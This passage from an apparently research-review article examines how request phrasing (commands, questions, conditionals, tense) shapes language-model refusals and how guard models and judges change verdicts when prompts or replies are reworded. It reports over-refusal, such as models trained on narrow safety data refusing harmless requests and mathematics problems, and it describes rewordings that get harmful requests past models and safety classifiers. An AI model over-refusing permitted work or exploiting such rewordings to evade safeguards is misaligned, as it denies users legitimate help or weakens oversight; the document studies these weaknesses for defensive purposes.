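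The comparison with random features is also biased towards the chosen feature. Klerings and colleagues selected that feature because it raised the refusal signal, then used the steering strength that raised the signal most. The random features had neither advantage. Better controls would be features that raise the refusal signal equally but don't vary with grammatical form, each steered at its own best strength. If these also turned every harmful answer into a refusal, the 100% result would be little evidence about the role of grammar in particular.

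### A joint condition or a sum

Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal depends on harm and form together, and they compare the mechanism to a "soft AND-gate", after the circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on. They reason that the command signal needed some sign of harm to work with, because it turned every harmful answer into a refusal but only about half of the harmless ones. Harm could sustain a refusal without the command signal, since removing the signal rarely produced a harmful answer. Everyday commands almost never led to refusals.

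The same results would follow if the model simply added the two signals together and refused when the total was high enough. Take an invented model that refuses when the total exceeds 10. A command adds 2 points, a conditional adds none, and steering adds 5:

| Request | Harm signal | As a command | As a conditional | As a conditional with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrantly harmful | 12 | 14, refuses | 12, refuses | 17, refuses |
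| Less obviously harmful | 9 | 11, refuses | 9, answers | 14, refuses |
| Harmless, on a similar subject | 6 | 8, answers | 6, answers | 11, refuses |
| Everyday | 0 | 2, answers | 0, answers | 5, answers |

The grammatical form of a request changes the outcome only when the request is near the refusal threshold. Steering affects harmful requests more than harmless ones because harmful requests start closer to that threshold. A shift in threshold, the pattern found earlier in Gemma 2 2B's refusals, would also look like this inside the model.

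The two accounts predict different responses to everyday requests. If the signals add up, a strong enough command signal should make the model refuse even a request to summarise a letter. If refusal requires both signals, the command signal alone should not cause a refusal, however strong it is. Klerings and colleagues tested everyday commands without steering but not with it, so their results don't show which account is correct.

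The command form makes refusal more likely, but a model can refuse without it. Gemma 2 2B refused some requests in every form, including 8 of the harmless conditionals. The paper's conclusion that syntax is "a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal" is therefore too strong.

### Mood or being told to do something

A language model wrote the label suggesting that the main feature represents the imperative mood, and Klerings and colleagues treat such labels only as rough guides. A feature that is active on imperative verbs might represent something broader, such as a user asking the model to do something or to explain how to do it.

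Several of their other results fit the broader interpretation better. They steered with eight more features in Gemma 2 2B, two of which had labels about phrases starting with "how to". Strengthening one of these two turned 96% of the harmful answers into refusals, and strengthening the other turned 91%. Another feature, with a label about queries and requests for information, turned 78%. We would not expect this if the effect came purely from grammatical mood, since queries are grammatically the opposite of commands. The features in Qwen and Llama likewise have labels about instructions or guidance, which a user can ask for in any mood.

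The broader interpretation would also explain why Gemma 2 2B treated "I would like to know how to" much like a command. Measuring the feature's activation on different sentences could test this. If the feature represents a request for instructions, it should be active on "I would like to know how to open a locked suitcase" and "Can you tell me how to open a locked suitcase?" If it represents the imperative mood, it should be inactive on both but active on imperatives that don't ask for instructions, such as "Have a nice trip". Klerings and colleagues do not report this comparison.

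Either way, refusal would depend partly on phrasing, but the interpretation affects which rewordings are likely to weaken it. If only grammatical mood matters, every question would be riskier than the command. If refusal depends on how openly the user asks for help, "How do I open it?" should be less risky than "How do people open it?"

The steering results come from three models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the details could differ in other models, even closely related ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models, each with about 1 billion parameters, that had the same training data but different random seeds in pretraining. The same attack template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. Finding similar features in three separately developed models makes it less likely that the effect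 is peculiar to one training run, but doesn't show that the largest current models use the same mechanism.

### Do different tenses prevent refusal from carrying over?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that refusal carries over between languages but not between tenses because tenses need distinct representations. They did not test this explanation inside a model.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) later provided evidence for part of the hypothesis in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. Using ordinary sentences, they found separate directions for the past, present and future inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Simple probes identified a sentence's tense almost perfectly. When the researchers added a tense direction during open-ended generation, the resulting sentence was in the intended tense 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen.

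Distinct representations of tense do not by themselves explain the missing refusals, because a model can represent two properties at once without mixing them up. The same study found that the directions for tense and for aspect, which distinguishes "she drove" from "she was driving", were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. If harm and tense were equally separate, a rule that depended only on harm would work in every tense. The comparison with languages supports this, since a model must also represent which language a user is writing in, if only to reply in it, and refusal still carries over between languages.

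The hypothesis therefore also requires that refusal training make the refusal signal depend on tense as well as harm. A distinct representation of tense makes this possible, but whether it happens depends on what the model learns from its training examples. The steering experiments on mood looked for a similar dependence and found some evidence of it. No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment for tense, which would add the present-tense direction to a harmful question about the past and check whether the model then refuses.

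## How training data ties refusal to form

A model that refuses harmful requests only when they are phrased like its training examples has taken a shortcut. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the correct output during training but isn't what makes that output correct. Take an invented training set of 1,000 requests:

| | Commands | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, paired with a refusal | 98 | 2 |
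| Harmless, paired with an answer | 800 | 100 |

The rule "refuse if harmful" fits all 1,000 examples, and "refuse if harmful and a command" fits 998. Only the two harmful questions push the model towards the first rule. A cruder rule, "refuse every command", fails on the 800 harmless commands. Without those commands, it would fit 198 of the remaining 200 examples, as many as "refuse if harmful and a command". The harmless examples therefore also affect which shortcuts a model can learn.

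R2D2, the model in the past-tense study with extra training against automated attacks, seems to have learned something close to the cruder rule. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) reports that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that it showed the same contrast with a harmful request. The paper attributes this to the harmful requests in such training data, which are mostly commands. R2D2 learned the shortcut even though seven in eight of its training examples came from ordinary, harmless data. However, these observations come from informal chats with the model. In a small test, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of politely worded harmful requests, so it still refused many requests that were not blunt commands.

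### Safety training on questions and on commands

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared safety training examples phrased as questions with examples phrased as commands. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote safe replies, mostly refusals, and turned each question into a command, so that "How do I ...?" might become "Write a step-by-step guide to ...". The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus safety examples that were all questions, all commands, or half of each.

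Another model scored the replies for harmfulness. LLaMA complied with harmful commands more often after training on questions than after training on commands or on the mixture. The question-trained model's average harmfulness score was still low, so some of what it learned from questions carried over to commands.

The rewriting changed more than grammatical mood, however. The instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo asked for varied commands, and one sample rewording turned a "how do I" question into a request for a poem. Many of the test commands also asked for a piece of writing, such as a list or a plan. Training on commands may have helped partly because it included requests of this kind. Bianchi and colleagues caution that their test prompts varied little in phrasing.

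Klerings and colleagues found the opposite weakness in 2026. When all the safety examples were commands, their model gave no harmful answers to commands, but within ten tries it answered 38% of present-tense questions and 85% of conditionals. In each study, the model was weaker on forms missing from its safety data, which suggests that coverage matters more than anything special about questions. If questions were just harder to refuse than commands, training on questions should have been enough to protect against commands.

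### What post-training data contain

To find out which forms models see in post-training, Klerings and colleagues examined the data for three open model families. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up the following shares:

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
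| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the prompts were in the active voice. Chatbot users seem to write a smaller share of commands than these prompts contain, judging by the ChatGPT conversations that Šekrst and Karlić sampled, although their classification had a separate category for indirect requests.

These totals include mathematics, ordinary chat and many other tasks, but a model learns to refuse mainly from the safety examples. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the safety examples have a more even mix of commands and questions, yet models from both families still answer far more harmful requests phrased as conditionals than as commands. Klerings and colleagues argue that the bias towards commands in the rest of the data is too strong for the safety examples to overcome.

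An even mix of commands and questions could also hide a link between form and refusal. Suppose a safety dataset has 500 harmful commands with refusals and 500 harmless questions with answers. A model could fit this data perfectly by refusing every command and answering every question. To detect this shortcut, researchers would need to count commands and questions separately among the refused prompts and the answered ones. Klerings and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not count conditionals or noun phrases, so even a balanced set could contain very few examples of the forms that models handle worst.

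The share of commands in supervised fine-tuning does not predict the size of the gap across the three families. Apertus has the lowest share, but Apertus 8B had the widest worst-form gap of the 16 models tested. This comparison is weak evidence because the families differ in many other ways.

### Retraining with different safety examples

A training experiment can test the cause more directly than counts can. Klerings and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning because the gap was already present after that stage in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Later stages narrowed it for some forms and widened it for others.

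They started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training, and used a tenth of Tulu 3's supervised data. To save computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1%, because supervised fine-tuning without preference tuning tends to make models refuse too often.

One run had no safety examples. Another had safety examples only in the form of commands. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B had reworded the safety prompts into a mixture of forms. The compliance rates within ten tries were:

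| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusal carried over from commands to other forms, but unevenly. Safety training on commands cut compliance with statements by about four fifths and with the four kinds of question by between a third and a half, compared with training that included no safety examples, but it hardly affected compliance with conditionals. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements both make a harmful aim explicit, which would explain why training on one protects against the other.

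With mixed forms in the training data, compliance fell by 28 to 77 percentage points for six of the eight forms, and the average across all eight fell from 41% to about 12%. The worst-case rate fell from 85% to 23%, which is the new rate for commands. The paper's introduction gives the new worst-case rate as 8%, but that is the rate for conditionals.

The researchers also gave each model four tests of general ability:

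| Test | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 59.8 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 62.3 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 77.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.2 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

The model trained on mixed forms scored slightly higher than the one trained on commands in three tests and slightly lower in the fourth. Differences this small could be due to chance, and they are not evidence that varied safety examples made the model less capable.

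### What the experiment says about cause

The two runs with safety examples differed mainly in the form of those examples. The fall from 85% to 8% for conditionals is therefore good evidence that the form of safety data can cause a model to refuse requests in some forms but not others. The steering experiments could not show this because they only changed activations in a model that was already trained.

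Safety data cannot be the whole cause, however. Without any safety examples, the model complied with 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands, a gap of 52 points. Adding safety examples phrased as commands widened the gap to 85 points, because the model then complied with far fewer commands but almost as many conditionals. The original gap must come from pretraining or from the rest of the Tulu data, and the experiment does not show which.

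The result also weakens the researchers' explanation for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. In the run with mixed forms, 99% of the examples came from the rest of the Tulu data, which is mostly commands, yet the model no longer favoured conditionals. So a bias towards commands in the other data doesn't always outweigh varied safety examples. The released models' safety data may lack conditionals, or may pair questions with answers more often than with refusals. Keeping the safety examples fixed while varying the share of commands in the other data would test the researchers' explanation directly.

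The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, reworded both the training prompts and the test prompts, following the same kind of instructions. If it began most of its conditionals with "If someone were to", the retrained model could have learned to recognise that opening, which would be another shortcut that the test would not have revealed. The retrained model might then do worse on conditionals written by people.

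### What varied safety examples may cost

The rise from 0% to 23% for commands is a serious drawback because commands are a common way to ask for something. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because the rest of the data strongly reinforces following commands and because the mixed set contains fewer harmful commands paired with refusals.

Out of every 10,000 training examples, about 100 are safety examples. If these were spread evenly over eight forms, only 12 or 13 would be harmful commands, compared with roughly 7,000 ordinary commands that the model learns to follow. Developers could instead keep all 100 harmful commands and add the reworded versions to them. Klerings and colleagues did not try this, but they think the problem might shrink with more training data.

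False refusals could also increase if harmless conditionals are rare in the rest of the data, because most of the conditionals the model sees in training would then be harmful. The rule "refuse conditionals" would fit the data nearly as well as "refuse if harmful". A model that had learned the first rule would have a low compliance rate for conditionals, but it would also refuse a traveller who asks, "If someone were to open a locked suitcase without the key, how would they do it?"

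Klerings and colleagues do not report false refusal rates for the retrained models, and the four ability tests do not measure how a model responds to harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The researchers could easily check this, since they already had 100 such requests in all eight forms.

### When a word becomes a reason to refuse

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of false refusal in models that take both images and text. In VLGuard, a safety dataset for such models, over 80% of the safe queries begin with "What", and the training data pairs them with answers. Only unsafe queries begin with "Share", and they are paired with refusals.

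LLaVA-1.5 7B was tested before and after fine-tuning on VLGuard. In the table, "reworded" means that unsafe queries began with "What" and safe queries began with "Share". Three rewordings were allowed for unsafe queries and one for safe queries.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries answered, original | 64% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe queries answered, reworded | 90% | 55% |
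| Safe queries refused, original | 0.4% | 4% |
| Safe queries refused, reworded | 0.4% | 92% |

Before fine-tuning, "Share" did not increase refusals of safe queries, so fine-tuning must have created this link. The effect of "What" partly predates fine-tuning, since "What" also raised compliance in the original model. Trying more paraphrases does not explain the result after fine-tuning, because paraphrases that did not begin with "What" rarely worked.

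Chen and colleagues also trained models to lose harmful knowledge instead of learning from sample refusals. With one such method, beginning a safe query with "Share" raised refusals only from 1% to 8%, as we would expect if training on sample refusals creates most of the link between a request's form and refusal.

Models can also come to associate the ordinary details of a harmful request with refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. One prompt became a request to explain how to access an office filing cabinet legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4% of the resulting harmless prompts. After safety training that included harmless examples, it refused 71% of them.

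That rate was 71% after light paraphrasing but fell to 45% with a vaguer version that dropped details such as the filing cabinet. The subject of the prompt therefore mattered more than its exact wording. The published examples are all commands, so they do not show what would happen with questions.

Harmless training examples can break the link between form and refusal if they resemble the harmful ones closely enough. When Xue and colleagues trained a Llama model with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, it refused 96% of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless examples made from the harmful prompts, the same model refused 1%. *How I Aligned Your Model* similarly fills the same sentence templates with harmful and harmless content, so that a model can't predict the correct response from the template alone.

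The wording of the refusals also matters. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) links repeated stock phrases in safety data to shortcut learning and overconfident refusals. In an experiment with four base models, *Refuse without Refusal* kept the requests the same and changed only the sample replies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests in one benchmark when the sample replies combined a stock refusal with an explanation, and 71% when they gave only the explanation. Its compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Varying the form of the requests may therefore not be enough if every refusal begins with the same sentence.

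### When harmless examples make a form look safe

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. The model then answered more harmful requests overall, with the largest increase for those in the style it had trained on.

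They then tried to prevent this with a small number of safety examples from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. When they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 requests for poems without safety examples, compliance with harmful requests for poems rose by 39 points. Safety examples in their original, varied wording limited the rise to 17 points. With 50 safety examples reworded as requests for poems, compliance instead fell by about 2 points. This supports the explanation for the 23% compliance with commands in the retraining experiment, since a model trained to answer thousands of requests in one form may also need training examples of refusals in that form.

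However, a request for a poem differs from a request for an explanation in content as well as form. Whether the phrase asking for a list or poem came at the start or end of the request made little difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the kind of text requested and not to sentence structure.

The same problem affects their survey of 36 models. They removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests and found that 32 of the models complied more often when the phrase was present. But "healthy snacks" asks for less than "create a list of healthy snacks", and a harmless description can satisfy it. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the phrases that raised compliance also appeared more often in that data. This fits with familiar wording encouraging compliance, but it is only a correlation.

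### Sentence structure as a cue

A task unrelated to safety provides evidence that a model can rely on sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, or recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template, and a model that relies on it may answer "France" to both.

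One study fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 factual statements. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a creative work, had its own template. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave the right answer 94% of the time when a fact appeared in its usual template but only 40% of the time when it appeared in the template for another kind of fact. Replacing words in the usual template with their opposites barely lowered its accuracy, to 93%. The smaller models' accuracy fell similarly when templates were swapped, so greater size did not stop the models from relying on the template.

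Shaib and colleagues' test of refusals gives much less support to an effect of grammar. OLMo 2 7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. They then put a sentence before each request, taken from training data for reasoning exercises, which contains no refusals, and the refusal rate fell to 2.5%. But when they replaced words in that sentence with synonyms and kept its grammar, the model refused 36%, nearly as many as without the sentence. The exact words evidently mattered more than the grammar.

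Sentences from mathematics data had the opposite effect when they came after the request, raising refusals to 65%. The added sentences also contained a task, so when the model did not refuse, it may have been answering that task instead of the harmful request.

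## Safety classifiers and judges that respond to wording

Guard models and judges can learn the same kinds of shortcuts from their training examples as chat models do. If a guard shares the chat model's weaknesses, a reworded request can get past both. A judge with such a shortcut distorts the compliance rates in refusal studies.

### From text to label

Llama Guard 3 classifies a conversation by writing a short assessment. Its prompt, reproduced in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), contains a list of harm categories, the conversation and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. WildGuard takes a request and a reply and classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

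Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate a probability. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible verdicts gives a score between 0 and 1:

p = P("safe") / (P("safe") + P("unsafe")).

A threshold turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight change in wording can lower a text's score from 0.51 to 0.49 and change its label from safe to unsafe. A text that scores 0.05 should change label only if the new wording changes its score a lot. Operators can also choose a threshold by its false alarm rate. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an application may ask the user to clarify a flagged prompt, send it to a larger model or pass it to a human reviewer instead of blocking it.

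A guard that screens prompts has to predict from the request alone whether an answer would be harmful. It can stop an exchange before the model produces harmful text, but it depends on wording that the user can change. A guard that screens replies can check whether the reply contains a working method or only harmless text. The form of the request affects this guard less directly, for instance when a request for a story produces a story. It also has to recognise refusals as safe, and it can get this wrong. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which would get the second refusal labelled "unsafe".

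Errors are easier to count for prompts than for replies. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested the same guards on both, with and without retrieved documents added to the request. All the requests were harmful, so every "safe" label on a prompt was a mistake. The replies had no known labels, so a changed verdict showed only that the guard was inconsistent. The researchers labelled 150 of these changes by hand to check whether the guard had become less safe.

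### Prompt screening

No published study appears to have given a guard the same harmful requests as commands, questions and conditionals, together with matching harmless ones. The nearest is Karne's, which varied how explicitly 647 requests stated their aim. The guards flagged the following shares:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
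| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The guards tended to miss the requests that the chat model answered. Gemma 4 31B refused 344 requests only when they were worded bluntly. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through in a wording that Gemma answered, and the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, let 153 through. Adding a second monitor helped little. The best pair let 108 through but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 116 through when Karne allowed it the same rate of false alarms.

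Indirect wording also makes a guard less likely to flag harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% after Karne rewrote them to be indirect. Combining these rates with the table shows that, from direct to indirect wording, the threshold (c) rises from about 0.5 to about 1.4 and discrimination (d′) falls from about 3.4 to about 2.3. The comparison is rough because the original harmless prompts were not all direct, but it suggests that indirect wording makes the guard more permissive and less able to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

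Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly as it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect wording raised the share of requests it flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. The same difference calculated from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%, and a random change of equal size had no effect. Bluntness therefore counts as evidence of harm in this guard, even when the difference is calculated from harmless prompts.

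Retraining the guard on several wordings reduced the problem, but only when harmless prompts came in those wordings too:

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests flagged | Harmless indirect prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

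The test set is 105 harmful requests that Karne held back from training and that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. In the third row, indirect wording appeared in training mostly with the label "unsafe", and the guard became more likely to flag it. The reverse happened when Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the data in the second row. Many of those prompts were indirect, and the guard's detection rate fell from 42% to 4%. As in the retraining of chat models, a form that appears under one label becomes a sign of that label.

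There is less evidence on framing. In Karne's tests, the original Qwen3Guard flagged on average 8% of harmful requests that came with a persuasive reason. For three chat models, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found 366, 411 and 568 persuasive harmful requests that the model answered and that both Llama Guard 3 and an activation-based detector passed. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its own guard missed some indirect phrasings with no explicitly harmful words and some requests for misinformation presented as ordinary writing tasks. None of these results compares a framed request with its plain version, so they can't show how much of the failure is due to the framing.

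The best evidence against sensitivity to wording comes from guards that monitor AI agents. Before an agent uses a tool, the guard judges whether the action is safe given the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded 58 user requests in six ways in English, including terse, casual and politely verbose versions, and kept the 1,220 actions unchanged. As a noise baseline, they measured how often verdicts changed when only the spacing was altered. Averaged over the rewordings, the rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 percentage points above this baseline for general-purpose models used as guards, and 3.5 and 1.8 points above it for two purpose-built guards. Translating the requests had a larger effect than rewording them.

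This result is encouraging for guards that judge an agent's actions, but it is weak evidence about guards that screen harmful requests. When a guard judges an action, the evidence of danger is often in the agent's earlier steps. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was stable under rewording because it didn't need the user's request. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the request altogether.

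### Paraphrased replies

Researchers have studied replies more closely. Pinneri and Louizos tested a larger and a smaller guard model from each of three families. They took replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of hostile and neutral statements about social groups, and had the small language model Qwen 1.5 4B paraphrase each reply without changing its meaning or tone.

They grouped the replies by the guard's score for the original wording. A score of up to 0.25 counted as confidently unsafe and a score of at least 0.75 as confidently safe. The flip rate here is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original:

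| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising because those scores start near the threshold. The left column is more worrying because it shows that a guard may reject a reply with high confidence and still accept it when it is reworded. The opposite change, from acceptance to rejection, hardly ever happens.

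The left column probably exaggerates how fragile a typical "unsafe" verdict is, because a reply counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 7% chance of flipping the label, about half of the replies would count as flipped.

The groups also seem to differ greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 replies, whereas rates such as 75%, 60% and 50% are typical of small groups. When a guard scores nearly every reply as safe, some of its few very low scores will result from chance features of the wording, and paraphrases of those replies will tend to score higher. The replies had no human labels, so a flip to "safe" could correct a false alarm.

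Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning. For example, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and its paraphrase, "Prevent any unauthorized access", scored 0.90, but the paraphrase excludes only people without permission. Qwen 1.5 4B also checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by human ratings. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised this to 92% but missed most of the true paraphrases.

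### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a reply the same score. For each set of n paraphrases with scores pᵢ, they chose a target t and reduced the average distance from it:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − t|.

The method needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores. Using the mean as the target pushes guards towards "safe". Suppose five versions of a harmful reply score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99. Three of the five are labelled "unsafe", but the mean is 0.51, so the guard would be trained to label all five "safe". The opposite mistake is rarer. As the table shows, replies first scored as confidently unsafe often have a paraphrase that scores as safe, while replies first scored as safe almost never have one that scores as unsafe, so averaging raises low scores more than it lowers high ones.

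A guard that has drifted in this way looks very consistent, because a guard that labels everything safe never changes its verdict. After training on the mean, some guards no longer gave any reply a confidently unsafe score. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, fell slightly. Training on the median had much the same result.

Pinneri and Louizos instead chose the target according to the shape of the scores. They converted each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and used the quartiles to check whether the scores had a long tail. If a few versions scored much safer than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in the example. If a few scored much less safe, they used the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetrical scores they used the 40th, a little below the middle. The results were:

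| Guard model | Average flip rate before | After | BeaverTails accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% | 25% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% | 18% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 28% | 9% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28% | 15% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% | 16% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% | 7% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

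Flip rates fell by about half or more, and accuracy rose in five of the six models. But the two ShieldGemma models were still wrong on more than half of the replies, which shows the limit of the method. If a guard scores every version of a harmful reply at 0.9, the loss is already zero and training changes nothing. If the guard flags only one version out of ten, training teaches it not to flag that version, whether or not the flag was right.

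The trained guards might also have learned the habits of the model that wrote the paraphrases. To check this, Pinneri and Louizos restyled replies as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which had appeared in training. Each cell gives the flip rate before and after training:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
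| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 10% |

After training, all six rates in the left column fell, but four of the other twelve rose, so the results only partly support their conclusion that the gains carry over to new styles. Three of the four rises are among the confidently safe replies, which were by far the largest group in the earlier test. If the proportions are similar here, those three guards may flip more replies overall than they did before training. In the right column, a stronger change of style made the untrained guards reject between 6% and 49% of the replies they had confidently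 accepted, so the flip rates of under 1% applied only to mild paraphrases.

A rise in the right column is not necessarily bad for safety. These flips go from safe to unsafe, and the training targets lean towards caution, so some may be harmful replies that the guard now flags in at least one style. Others will be false alarms. The "before" and "after" groups also contain different replies, because the grouping depends on each guard's current scores. For example, the score of one sentence that belittled women fell from 0.94 to 0.44 during training, which moved it from the safe group to the ambiguous one.

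Temperature scaling shows how misleading these groups can be. It makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme together but leaves each one on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change any labels. Yet Pinneri and Louizos report that it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. It can only have done so by changing which replies were in the group.

### Judges and the style of a reply

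Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had human labels for their test. They took 100 replies from a dataset on which three people had voted, half of them harmful, and had a language model restyle each as a list, a news report and a story. A human annotator who did not see the original labels agreed with them for every list and story and for 99% of the news reports. The judges missed the following shares of the harmful replies:

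| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one counts for 2 percentage points. HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that comes with a popular benchmark, went from 6 misses to 18. This increase is too large to attribute to chance, whichever replies it missed each time (p is at most about 0.02 in a McNemar test). WildGuard went from 1 miss to 6. That increase is only suggestive, because the same test would give p = 0.06 even if all the changes were in the same direction.

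The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms on them. The false-alarm rate of HarmBench's judge fell from 22% to 14%. Story style seems to have made these judges more lenient in general, much as the conditional made Gemma 2 2B refuse less in general. Llama Guard 3 became stricter, and its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%.

To avoid any doubt about restyling, Zhou, Ye and colleagues left each reply unchanged and added a fixed piece of text before or after it. They tried nine such additions on 600 replies with eight judges. Most judges' verdicts hardly changed. The eight included a simple keyword filter as a baseline, and one addition reversed all 287 of its correct verdicts on refusals. Among the seven judges that used language models, the two largest effects were on GPT-4o-mini, where one addition changed 19.9% of correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe",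 and on Llama Guard 4, where another changed 12.3%. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2%, which was within its noise.

Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten came from wrong labels in the original dataset. Additions that affected only the tone had small effects, at most about 5% for any judge. The largest effects came from additions that also made a new claim. These left the harmful text intact, though a new claim could be considered more than a change in style.

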